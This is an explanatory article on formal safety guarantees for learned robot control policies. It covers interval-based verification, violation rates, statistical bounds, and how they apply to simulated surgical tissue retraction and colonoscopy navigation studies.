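# Formal safety guarantees for learned policies: what they prove, what they assume, and how far they reach into clinical use

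## What does it mean to say that a learned policy has been proved safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how hardware or software will behave. Engineers developed it for circuits and conventional programs, and over roughly the past decade researchers have extended it to learned policies. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. An engineer can write a policy by hand, as for a thermostat, but a learned policy comes from training. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings are adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will do in an untested situation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this opacity among the main obstacles to using learned policies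 where failure could be catastrophic, along with the networks' poor performance in conditions unlike those of training.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to move a surgical robot's arm in a simulated operation. They report in the abstract that "a formal analysis guarantees safety with high confidence". The strength of that claim depends on what "guarantees", "safety" and "confidence" mean, and researchers use "guarantees" for at least four different results.

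### A robot arm that must not touch bone

In keyhole surgery on a kidney, an instrument on a robot arm may have to grasp the fat covering the organ and lift it aside so that the surgeon can reach a tumour. The ribs and spine are close by. Suppose that a network controls the arm. At each step, it receives the positions of the instrument's tip and the target, and scores seven possible moves (left, right, up, down, forward, back and stay). The arm makes the move with the highest score. This mapping from positions to moves is the policy.

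The usual way to train it is reinforcement learning. The arm starts with more or less random moves and receives a numerical reward after each one, higher when the tip gets nearer to the target and lower when it hits something. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that it gives higher scores to moves that led to a high total reward. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

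Training takes a very large number of attempts, many of them bad, so it happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm and the tissue would respond. The penalty for collisions makes contact with bone less likely but doesn't rule it out. An algorithm that maximises total reward can still produce a policy that includes a disastrous move, if the move is rare enough to reduce the average reward only slightly.

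A person can follow the instruction "do not touch bone", but a program needs a safety property, a statement of what must not happen that is precise enough to check mechanically. One such property could restrict single decisions by requiring that "left" never have the highest score when the tip is within 2 mm of a rib on its left. Another could restrict the whole operation by requiring that the tip never enter the space that bone occupies. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the second property is written □¬bone, "always not bone". An arm could satisfy the first property and still hit the spine while moving down. Some properties cannot be checked at any single moment. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) gives the example of a limit on a vehicle's average speed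 over a stretch of time.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a policy satisfies a property in every case in a stated set. For the rule about "left", a common technique is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. The verifier starts with the range "0 to 2 mm from the rib" and carries it through the network's arithmetic layer by layer to get a range for each score. If the score of "left" must lie between 0.1 and 0.4 and that of "stay" between 0.6 and 0.9, then "left" cannot have the highest score anywhere in the region, so one calculation covers infinitely many positions. If the two ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. The verifier then divides the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

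Verification sometimes ends in a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the property. For example, when the tip is 1.3 mm from the rib and the target is just beyond it, the policy gives "left" the highest score. A verifier may also have to give up without an answer. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that the problem is NP-hard, so in practice the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

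Testing, by contrast, checks the policy only on cases that a tester chooses. Testing a 10 cm cube of tissue at half-millimetre spacing means covering about eight million positions for a single position of the target, and the network could still choose the wrong move between two neighbouring test points. A directed search for counterexamples, called falsification, finds faults more efficiently, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that an unsuccessful search guarantees nothing. Pore and colleagues reject plain testing for the same reason, arguing that running the network many times and counting the unsafe outcomes gives only empirical evidence. When they write "guarantees", they are therefore claiming something that testing could not have established.

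### Four results called guarantees

The most limited of the four is a step-wise proof, which shows that every input in a region gives an allowed action. If f is the network, X the region of inputs and Y the set of forbidden outputs, the verifier proves that f(x) lies outside Y for every x in X. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile robot that has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains all sensor readings within a fixed error of the true ones, and the property holds if "forward" never gets the highest score. The calculation covers only the network and doesn't model tissue, bone or the passage of time, which is a large part of why these tools are the most mature ones available. The proof assumes that X contains the readings that will occur in the dangerous situation, and that avoiding the forbidden action there is what safety requires. The result has no confidence level, because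 the property either holds throughout X or does not.

A closed-loop proof shows that the policy, started in any permitted state, will never enter a harmful state at any step as it acts. To prove this, the verifier needs an environment model, which is a mathematical description of where the tip and the tissue go after each move.

One method, reachability analysis, starts with all permitted starting positions and computes a set certain to contain every position after one move, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches bone, the arm is safe in the model for that many moves. Each set may include positions the arm cannot reach, and these extra positions can accumulate over a long procedure until a safe policy becomes impossible to certify. A barrier function avoids the step-by-step calculation by assigning a number to every state. The number is negative at every permitted start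 and positive at every harmful state, and no step of the policy can change it from negative to positive. If such a function exists, the arm never reaches bone in the model, however long it runs.

"Confidence" has no technical role here either. The proof covers the patient only if the model includes everything the patient's body may do. Marzari and colleagues observe that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated.

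Patients do not always respond to the same treatment in the same way, and for many medical decisions the claim that harm never happens is false. It then makes more sense to ask for the exact probability of harm. Once the policy is fixed, a Markov decision process has no choices left, only chance, so it becomes a Markov chain, and a program can calculate the probability of each outcome.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, explains the method with a toy model small enough to work through by hand. From the starting state, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, A leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2. A policy that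 always gives A therefore has a probability of death of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A policy that starts with B and continues with A has a probability of death of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. These figures are calculated without sampling, so they need no margin of error or confidence level. Gross contrasts them with statistical estimates of a treatment policy's value, which vary with the data. The calculation is exact, but its inputs, such as the 0.7 and the 0.2, are assumed. In the full sepsis model, the corresponding numbers come from about 17,000 patient records.

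All three results so far require access to the internals of either the network or a model of the patient. A statistical bound requires only the ability to run the policy. An evaluator runs it many times from randomly drawn starting conditions, counts the runs that end in harm, and concludes, at confidence level 1 − δ, that the probability of harm is at most ε. Here δ limits the chance that an unlucky sample has produced a false bound. Prashant and Easwaran use a statistical bound because model checking, which exhaustively examines a model's possible behaviours, needs transition dynamics that are often unavailable.

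Here "confidence" is a number that is valid only under certain conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies from the outside, gets its bound from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a formula that converts the number of failures in a set of runs into limits on the true failure probability. The formula is valid when the runs are independent and all come from the same distribution. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) draws random scenarios until enough have passed without a counterexample. Whenever a failure leads to retraining, the count restarts from zero, so the bound applies only to the policy that passes at the end.

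A statistical bound, like testing, relies on a finite number of cases, but the cases are drawn at random from a stated distribution, which supports a conclusion about the cases that nobody ran. It does not rule out disaster, since a bound on how often runs fail need not account for the worst run. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) draws this contrast between probabilistic and deterministic verification. Notation also varies between papers. *Unified Overview* writes β where others write δ, while Prashant and Easwaran use δ for the confidence itself.

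Pore and colleagues' verifier checks the network's decisions over regions of inputs, so it is a step-wise method. "High confidence" in the 2021 sentence has its ordinary English meaning, because their paper defines no confidence level, although a reader who knows the statistical usage could easily take it as a statistical claim.

### The common form

All four results have the same logical shape. If A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and P is the property, the analysis establishes

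(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ⇒ P.

For the arm, A₁ might be that the position readings are correct to within 1 mm, A₂ that the ribs lie where the scan shows them, and P that the tip never enters the marked space around the bone. In a statistical result, P is a statement about probability. The proof shows that P follows from the assumptions, but someone has to check by other means whether the patient's ribs lie where the scan shows them.

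If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The arm may still be safe, but the proof does not show that it is. Weakening the assumptions, for instance by allowing reading errors of 3 mm instead of 1 mm, makes a guarantee more useful. But the verifier then has to cover a larger region, which is more likely to contain a real counterexample, and it is more likely to run out of time. Manganaris and colleagues also find that methods that support more complex specifications typically scale less well and need stronger assumptions about the policy and its environment.

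Papers tend to state their assumptions in only a sentence or two. Pore and colleagues assume that the locations of the organs and the tumour are known from data gathered before the operation. The review *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) notes that the policy therefore depends heavily on how accurately another system extracts positions, and that the policy is not robust to patient movement. Assumptions about timing are easy to overlook. Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that a shield, a filter that replaces a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones, can fail dangerously if its design ignores delays in the sensor data. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment, and call this assumption trivial.

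The table sorts such assumptions by subject.

| Subject | Assumption | For the robot arm | Results that rest on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The written property captures the harm that clinicians want to prevent | Keeping the tip out of the marked space keeps the whole instrument off bone | All four |
| Inputs | The policy's readings are accurate within the stated error, arrive on time and fall within the range that the analysis covered | The positions of tip, target and ribs are correct and current | All four |
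| Environment model | The model or simulator reproduces the responses of patient and device | Fat stretches and slips as in the simulator, and the patient moves only as the model allows | Closed-loop proof; exact probability; statistical bound from simulated runs |
| Data | The records or sampled runs represent the cases to come | Simulated anatomies resemble the next patient's, and the runs are independent | Exact probability from a model built on records; statistical bound |
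| Software | The analysis program is correct, and the policy it analysed is the policy that runs | The arm's computer uses the same network, with the same arithmetic and no later update | All four |
| Conditions of use | Staff use the policy only in the situations that the analysis covered | The operation and the instrument are the same, and nobody moves the arm by hand midway | All four |

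## What did the surgical studies behind the claim verify?

Pore and colleagues simulated tissue retraction during a partial nephrectomy, in which a surgeon removes a tumour from a kidney and leaves the rest of the organ in place. In the simulation, an arm of the da Vinci system, a surgical robot that the surgeon steers from a console, lifts fat aside until the tumour is visible. Surgeons retract tissue in many phases of an operation, and each time they have to switch control to another arm or coordinate with an assistant. The group wanted to relieve them of that work.

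### A policy with eight inputs

The network has eight inputs: whether the gripper is open or closed, three coordinates for the instrument tip, three for the current target, and the distance between the tip and the target. While the gripper is open, the target is a point near the tumour. Once the gripper closes on the fat, the target becomes the place where the fat should end up. At each step the policy moves the tip 0.5 mm backward or forward along an axis, or keeps it still.

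The policy's inputs don't describe the ribs, the spine or any other organ, because the study assumes their positions are known. The policy can avoid bone only because training penalized certain coordinates. In a patient whose spine lies elsewhere, those coordinates would correspond to different anatomy.

The reward at each step depends on the distance to the target. It lies between −1 and −0.5 before the grasp and between −0.5 and 0 after it. The simulator subtracts a further 1 whenever the tip leaves a marked workspace or the arm touches an organ. Distance can change the reward by only 0.5 within a phase, so at any one step the penalty for a collision is larger than any gain from a better position. During the approach, the workspace is a cylinder that keeps the arm away from the ribs and the spinal column. Contact with soft tissue near the tumour doesn't count as a collision.

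Pore and colleagues trained one policy, Safe-PPO, with this penalty and another, Unsafe-PPO, without it. (PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is a common training algorithm that changes the policy only a little at each update.) The penalty barely reduced performance. Both policies learned the task in about 800 rounds of 2,000 steps. Over a grid of starting points, Safe-PPO exposed an average of 41% of the tumour's surface and Unsafe-PPO exposed 42%.

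### Eleven properties in place of "do not touch bone"

Because the verifier analyses only the network, the group had to express safety as a relation between the network's inputs and its scores. Each property has the form

if x₁ ∈ [a₁, b₁] and … and x₈ ∈ [a₈, b₈], then yⱼ > yᵢ.

The intervals define a box of situations. yᵢ is the score of the dangerous move, and yⱼ is the score of another move. If the tip is in the box, the dangerous move must score below the other one, so it cannot have the highest score. The approach phase has five such properties, one for each side of the workspace except the upper y limit, where there is no obstacle. The lifting phase has six. The hardest property to satisfy was the one for the lower x limit during the approach, because the spinal column lies on that side.

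These properties are a rough proxy for harm. They concern the position of the instrument's tip, but a collision can also involve the shaft behind it. Upper and lower limits along three axes describe a box, whereas the workspace for the approach is a cylinder. The agent also may not take the action it scores highest. Pore and colleagues write that it selects the best-scoring action "with some stochasticity". If the policy draws its moves at random in proportion to their scores, it can still make a lower-scoring one.

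Even a much longer list of properties can miss unsafe behavior. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli examined ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers use as a standard test for verifiers. One network satisfied all 15 of the usual properties for that system but still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56% on a set of safety-critical encounters.

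### Ranges, comparisons and splits

The same paper introduced ProVe, which works the same way as the verifier in the surgical study. Both tools carry ranges through the network and split a box whenever the score ranges overlap. The lowest possible sum combines the low ends of inputs with positive weights and the high ends of inputs with negative weights, because multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends of a range. If the highest possible score of the dangerous move is below the lowest possible score of the other move, the tool has proved the property for that box. If the dangerous move's lowest possible score is above the other's highest, every point in the box breaks the property.

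A toy network with two inputs is enough to show this. Let a be the distance from the tip to a rib on its left and b the distance to a target on the same side, both in millimetres. The network scores two moves:

left = max(0, a + b − 1)

stay = max(0, 2.6 + b − 2a)

The property requires "stay" to outscore "left" whenever a and b both lie between 0 and 2.

Over this whole region, a + b − 1 lies between −1 and 3. The network turns negative values into 0, so "left" scores between 0 and 3. The value of 2.6 + b − 2a ranges from −1.4, at the smallest b and largest a, to 4.6, which gives a score between 0 and 4.6. The two score ranges overlap, so there is no answer yet.

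Halving the range of each input gives four boxes. In the box where a and b are at most 1, "left" scores between 0 and 1 and "stay" between 0.6 and 3.6. These ranges still overlap, although "stay" scores higher everywhere in the box. "Left" reaches 1 only when b = 1, and "stay" drops to 0.6 only when b = 0. The target cannot be at both distances, but the calculation bounds the two scores separately, so it includes this impossible case. The other three boxes also give overlapping ranges.

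A second halving gives 16 boxes with sides of 0.5 mm. Where a and b both lie between 0.5 and 1, "left" still scores between 0 and 1, but "stay" now scores between 1.1 and 2.6, which proves the property there. The scores also prove it in the other seven boxes where a is at most 1. In the four boxes where a is at least 1.5, "left" always scores higher than "stay", so every point, such as a = 1.6 and b = 0.3, is a counterexample. When b is at most 0.5, for example, "left" scores between 0.5 and 1.5, and "stay" scores between 0 and 0.1. The four boxes where a lies between 1 and 1.5 remain undecided.

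In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, the Verona group (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) defined the violation rate as the percentage of the input region in which a policy breaks a safety property. A conventional verifier would stop at the first counterexample and report that the property fails. By the new measure, policies with equal rewards could differ greatly in safety. *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, later recast the idea as counting unsafe inputs, on the grounds that a yes or no gives too little information for tasks such as choosing between models.

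In the toy example, the tool has proved the property in half of the region, refuted it in a quarter and left a quarter undecided. The violation rate is therefore at least 25%, counting only the refuted boxes, and at most 50%, counting the undecided ones too. This network is small enough to solve by algebra, which shows that "left" wins exactly when a is greater than 1.2, so the true rate is 40%. Two more halvings narrow the limits to 37.5% and 43.75%. Splitting alone can never close the gap, because the scores change continuously and a strip of undecided boxes, however thin, always remains between the boxes where "left" always loses and those where it always wins.

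Ranges for real networks can be far looser than these. The 2020 paper reports a case in which a network's output varied by about 0.0091 over a region, while Neurify, an established verifier, calculated a range of 11. The region therefore has to be split finely, which takes a lot of computation. With seven continuous inputs, halving each once gives 128 boxes, and halving each three times gives about two million. ProVe analyses the boxes in parallel on a graphics processor and stops splitting at a precision the user chooses. For a mobile robot, this was the precision of the laser scanner.

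The formal definition in the ProVe paper counts only inputs for which every computed output breaks the property, so boxes still undecided at that limit drop out, as in the 25% figure above. But the paper also states that a rate of zero proves the property, which is true only if no undecided boxes are left or if they count as violations. Pore and colleagues write that the splitting continues until the tool can prove or disprove each piece, but they don't explain how they count pieces that stay undecided.

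### The rates for each property

The table gives the violation rates of the two retraction policies, in per cent.

| Phase | Limit of the workspace | Safe-PPO (with penalty) | Unsafe-PPO (without penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Lower x (towards the spine) | 24.4 | 91.4 |
| Approach | Upper x | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Approach | Lower y | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Approach | Lower z | 9.4 | 61.5 |
| Approach | Upper z | 0.0 | 29.8 |
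| Lifting | Lower x | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Lifting | Upper x | 0.0 | 20.7 |
| Lifting | Lower y | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Lifting | Upper y | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lifting | Lower z | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lifting | Upper z | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | | 3.07 | 27.02 |

The penalty brought five of the rates down to zero and reduced two others by a large factor. For the remaining four properties, the rate was zero with or without the penalty. The table gives one figure per property and no measure of spread, so it doesn't show how much the rates would differ in a second training run with the same penalty.

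Other policies in the study suggest that violation rates can vary widely. Halfway through training, Safe-PPO had a mean rate of 39.31%, worse than the policy trained without a penalty. Pore and colleagues also trained three policies with penalties for only some of the limits. The text reports no violations of the properties these policies were trained on, but the table shows rates of 14.3% for one policy and 1.6% for another. On limits outside their training, some of these policies had rates of up to 100%. Pore and colleagues suspect that a policy may compensate for one restriction by becoming unsafe in another direction.

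Safe-PPO failed formal verification in the ordinary sense, because the tool found counterexamples to two of the eleven properties. One of those two is meant to protect the spine, and the policy ranks the forbidden move too high over nearly a quarter of the box on that side. The abstract's "high confidence" does not seem to describe anything in these results. The nine violation rates of zero are proofs if the tool left no boxes undecided, and proofs need no such qualification. The mean violation rate of 3.07% gives the spine the same weight as a side where neither policy had any violations. Pore and colleagues warn that the average hides which violations would do the most damage.

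The remaining evidence comes from simulation. The group ran Safe-PPO for 1,000 episodes and plotted the states it passed through beside the inputs that cause violations. The policy rarely reached a violating state. This is probably the best support for the phrase, but the group rejects this kind of testing in the same paper. They also didn't report how many episodes reached a violating state, which is needed to calculate a confidence level. The group, including Marzari and Corsi, later developed ε-ProVe, which looks for safe regions by estimating the network's output ranges from samples, with a statistical guarantee that limits the error.

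The plots also raise doubts about whether all the violations could occur in practice. The eighth input, the distance, follows from the positions of tip and target, and in the simulated runs it varied linearly with the tip's position along the y axis. The verifier lets each input vary freely within its interval, so it can include cases in which the tip is at the target but the distance input indicates that it is far away. Only faulty software could produce such a mismatch in a real operation. These cases may account for part of the 24.4%, and to that extent the rate overstates the danger. Whether a share of volume can be read as a probability is a separate question.

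### Choosing a colonoscopy policy by proof

In the group's next surgical study, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used verification differently. They trained many policies and then used it to look for one with no violations.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon. The procedure can be painful, and in rare cases the instrument perforates the wall. Robotic systems often steer towards the darkest part of the image, which is usually the deepest. In a tight bend, this rule drives the tip towards the inner wall. Corsi and colleagues wanted a policy that learns to steer from the image without first locating the channel.

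The simulated endoscope tip is a rigid capsule, 36 mm long and 14 mm wide, that moves through deformable colon models built from CT scans. It moves forward at a constant 3 mm per second, and the policy chooses between turning up, down, left or right and going straight on. The policy's input is a very coarse image, a 4 by 4 grid in which each square has the average brightness of the pixels beneath it, scaled to between 0 and 1. These sixteen numbers were enough for navigation and kept the verification manageable, which a full camera image would not have done.

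The ordinary policies received a reward for reaching the end of the colon, with small deductions for remaining distance and for touching the wall. The others trained under an additional constraint on wall contact. Each time step in contact with the wall counted as 1, and the expected total per run, J_C, had to stay at or below 500. This limits only the average over runs, so a single run could exceed 500. The training algorithm maximises J_r − λ(J_C − 500), where J_r is the expected reward and λ is a weight that grows while J_C is above 500.

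The group trained 5,000 policies on the most difficult of four colon models and kept the 300 that reached the end most reliably with the fewest collisions. They then used the verifier VeriNet to check 300 policies from each training method against four properties, one for each direction of turning. Under the first property, "up" must not have the highest score when the top row of the grid is bright (all four values between 0.8 and 1) and the other twelve values are between 0 and 0.6. The other three properties apply the corresponding rule to the bottom row and the left and right columns. VeriNet reports only whether any input violates a property, so the results are counts of policies, not violation rates.

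| Policies with at least one counterexample, out of 300 | Ordinary training | Training with the cost constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Top bright, policy can turn up | 300 | 221 |
| Bottom bright, policy can turn down | 246 | 198 |
| Left bright, policy can turn left | 80 | 53 |
| Right bright, policy can turn right | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that passed all four** | **0** | **3** |

The group had selected the ordinary policies for their success in simulated runs, yet every one of them could turn towards a bright upper wall. Testing was unlikely to reveal this. In one example, changing a single square of the grid by 0.18 switched a policy from a safe action to the forbidden one. On one of the colon models, most of an ordinary policy's violations occurred at sharp bends, where a wrong turn matters most. The group suspects that training rarely produced images with a bright upper edge, so the policies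 never learned how to respond to them.

The cost constraint reduced failures unevenly, cutting those for "up" by about a quarter and leaving those for "right" almost unchanged. If passing one property had been independent of passing the others, about ten of the 300 constrained policies should have passed all four, but only three did. Three is a small number, but it fits the suspicion from the retraction study that a policy which avoids one wrong move tends to make another.

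Selecting three policies out of 300 does not weaken the result, because a proof about one network stays valid however many others failed. If the group had instead picked the three with the best test scores, luck might explain part of the success. Safety also did not reduce performance, at least in the simulator. One of the three policies navigated all four colon models, and on the three harder ones it took a shorter path than the ordinary policy.

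### Brightness as a substitute for distance

The proof shows that, for any grid of sixteen numbers in the four regions, none of three particular networks gives its highest score to a turn towards the bright side. Corsi and colleagues call these models "completely safe". That description follows from the proof only if brightness measures distance, with values from 0.8 to 1 meaning that the wall is near.

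This has a physical basis, since the lamp sits beside the camera and nearby tissue reflects more of its light. But the user chooses the thresholds. A wet surface can shine from further away, and a stain or shadow can darken a wall that is very close. Each square is also an average, so it may hide a small bright fold of tissue. The authors criticise the older method because lighting, focal length and the shape of the surrounding tissue make the darkest point an unreliable guide to depth, but their own properties rely on much the same relation between light and distance. They plan to test the policies under different illumination and with fluids, polyps and movement of the colon, the conditions most likely to disrupt that relation.

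The four regions also leave out some dangerous views. None of them includes an image with one square at 0.7 or an image that is bright all over. The paper's account of tight bends implies that a capsule facing the wall in one would see something like the second. No property restricts the policy for either kind of image. The properties also don't require the policy to do anything helpful. They forbid turning towards the bright side but allow going straight on, and the capsule has no stop action. The authors left this open deliberately, so that the policy could find its own way out.

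The training constraint allows an average of up to 500 time steps of wall contact per run. These may come from far fewer collisions, since a single touch can last many steps. Even so, a policy can satisfy all four properties and the constraint and still rub against the colon wall. The study does not measure the force of these contacts, which strongly affects whether the wall tears. *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the colonoscopy study when it warns that automated navigation can still lead to unsafe collisions if no human intervenes, and it proposes restoring human intervention.

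### Tests on real equipment

Both surgical studies were done entirely in simulation, and both papers list physical experiments as the next step. The group had already tried a similar experiment with tissue retraction before it began to verify its surgical policies. In *UnityFlexML*, Tagliabue, Pore and colleagues trained a policy for the same task with the same 0.5 mm moves, then transferred it to a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the robot, and ran it on a synthetic kidney under silicone fat.

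The arm reached the fat from all 25 starting positions. In nine cases it grasped the fat and completed the task, and in two more it grasped the fat but lost its grip. The authors attribute the failures to the simulator, which counts the fat as grasped once the tip comes within 2 mm of it, whereas a real gripper has to close on the material. The policy had therefore learned a task in which grasping, the hardest part, happened automatically. Analyzing the network alone would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the simulated tissue.

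The verified colonoscopy policies seem not to have been tested outside the simulator. Marzari's doctoral thesis from February 2026, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, presents the study again with the same 300 policies per method, the same counts and the same three successes, all from the virtual colon. The thesis also describes a transfer to real robots, but for a different task, navigating mobile robots around obstacles without a map.

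## Can a small share of unsafe inputs be read as a small probability of harm?

The violation rate is the share of the input volume that is unsafe, and the verifier computes it without any information about where the arm goes. It therefore does not bound the probability of a violation, although Pore and colleagues describe it as "an upper bound of the probability to violate the safety properties". A policy with a rate of 0.5% could break the property in more than one decision out of 200 if the arm often reaches the unsafe inputs.

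The phrase "upper bound" may refer to volume. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, so the rate is an upper limit on the unsafe share of the box. Bounding the probability of an unsafe input also requires an assumption about how often different inputs occur in use.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues interpret the violation rate as a probability under uniform sampling. If a toy network has a violation rate of 87.7%, an input drawn uniformly from the box has an 87.7% chance of breaking the property. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) show formally in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that counting unsafe inputs is the special case of calculating a probability in which the inputs follow a uniform distribution. A surgical arm doesn't visit positions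 uniformly, since it approaches from much the same side each time and moves toward the fat.

### Where the policy spends its steps

Let B be the box to which a property applies, U the unsafe part of it, and v the violation rate, which is the volume of U divided by the volume of B. The operating distribution describes how often the policy meets each situation in actual use. Let p(x) be its density at x, counting only the steps that fall inside B. The probability that such a step breaks the property is then

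P(U) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over U.

An even spread would have the density 1/vol(B) everywhere. Let M be the highest density in the box relative to that value, so that p(x) is never more than M/vol(B). It follows that

P(U) ≤ (M/vol(B)) × vol(U) = M × v.

M is at least 1, because the density averages to the even value over the whole box. M equals 1 only if the spread is even, and the 2021 statement is this case.

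Suppose, for simplicity, that the position of the tip is the only input, and that the unsafe region surrounds the grasping point and takes up 0.5% of the workspace's volume. If the workspace is a 50 mm cube, this region would be a cube with sides of about 8.5 mm. Every operation has to pass through it, and the arm may hover there while it lines up the gripper. If the policy spends 40% of its steps in the region, 40% of its decisions violate the property, which is 80 times the violation rate of 0.5%. M is then at least 80, so the bound is at least 40%.

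The rate can also overestimate how often a policy breaks the property, if the policy rarely enters the unsafe region or rarely enters the box at all. If a verifier has proved that U is empty, the probability of a violation is zero under any pattern of use. A small positive rate looks almost as good in a table but does not guarantee this.

The retraction policy may have no finite M. Its distance input follows from the two positions, so the states that can occur form a surface inside the box, and a surface has no volume. The operating distribution lies entirely on that surface, so its density there is infinite and the bound is useless. In principle, the unsafe region could be a very thin layer around the surface, in which case a policy would violate the property in every state it can reach while its violation rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

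Pore and colleagues' plots suggest that Safe-PPO rarely encounters most of its unsafe inputs. Most violations combine a low y coordinate of the tip (0 to 0.2 on a normalised scale) with a large distance (0.5 to 0.8), and this combination was rare in the simulated runs. But the evidence that it is rare comes from simulation, since the verifier only located the unsafe states.

The violation rate also depends on the size of the box, which the analyst chooses. The toy network in the previous section selects "left" whenever the rib is more than 1.2 mm away, so its violation rate is 40% over a range of 0 to 2 mm and 70% over a range of 0 to 4 mm.

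### From one decision to a whole operation

Even a correct probability per decision can be far smaller than the risk to a patient, because an operation consists of many decisions. At 0.5 mm per step, an operation of 200 steps covers at most 10 cm along an axis. If each step has a 0.1% probability of a violation and the steps are independent, the probability of completing the operation without a violation is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of operations would contain at least one.

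Steps half a millimetre apart are not independent, but the union bound does not require independence. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which here is 200 × 0.1% = 20%.

Dependence between steps can make the true share of operations with a violation much lower. The expected number of violations is 0.2 per operation with or without dependence, and the share of operations affected is that number divided by the average number of violations in an affected operation. If each affected operation has a single run of 20 violations, the share is 0.2/20, or 1%. Such runs are plausible, because an arm in an unsafe region will probably still be there at the next step. But the risk may then fall mainly on patients with a particular anatomy, and 1% would greatly understate the risk to them.

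To guarantee a risk below 0.1% per operation of 200 steps using the union bound, with no assumption about dependence between steps, the average risk per step has to be below five in a million. If Safe-PPO's mean violation rate of 3.07% is treated as a probability per step, the bound comes to 614%, and a bound above 100% places no limit on the risk per operation.

### Violations that do no harm

The probabilities so far are of violating a property, which is not the same as injuring someone. A policy that moves the tip 0.5 mm towards the spine from several millimetres away has violated the property, but it may move the tip back at the next step.

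In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found unsafe inputs for every one. They then added a shield, which replaced between 5.3% and 11.0% of the policies' actions. Without the shield, the collision rate was only 0.21% to 0.62%, so most of the replaced actions would evidently not have led to a collision.

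The probability of a violation is a safe overestimate of the probability of harm only if the properties cover every way of causing that harm. Otherwise, harm can occur without a violation, as with the aircraft network that satisfied all 15 properties and still had collisions.

### Counting and locating the unsafe inputs

Researchers have improved on the 2021 method by measuring the unsafe region more reliably and by accounting for how the policy is used. Marzari and colleagues worked on the measurement. Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the method halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. In the end every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adding up the unsafe pieces gives the violation rate.

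Counting unsafe inputs exactly is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula rather than finding one. The count took more than three hours for small networks with two inputs, and had not finished after 24 hours with five inputs.

The same paper therefore offers an approximate method, CountingProVe. It samples unsafe points, splits the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, then scales that count up to the full box. A single pass can be badly wrong, so the method reduces each estimate by a small factor and takes the lowest of 350 passes as a lower bound on the violation rate. That bound is too high only if all 350 reduced estimates are too high, which has a probability of at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting the safe inputs in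 the same way gives an upper bound. For one of the networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft system, the method bounded the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. The stated 99% confidence covers the algorithm's random choices, not how often an aircraft meets the unsafe inputs.

A count gives the size of the unsafe region but not its location. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the sampling tool ε-ProVe to list safe regions. The tool draws n random points from a box and accepts the box as safe if all of them satisfy the property. At least a share R of the box is then safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. For example, 919 points without a violation give 99% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe, but the remaining 0.5% could be the region around the grasping point.

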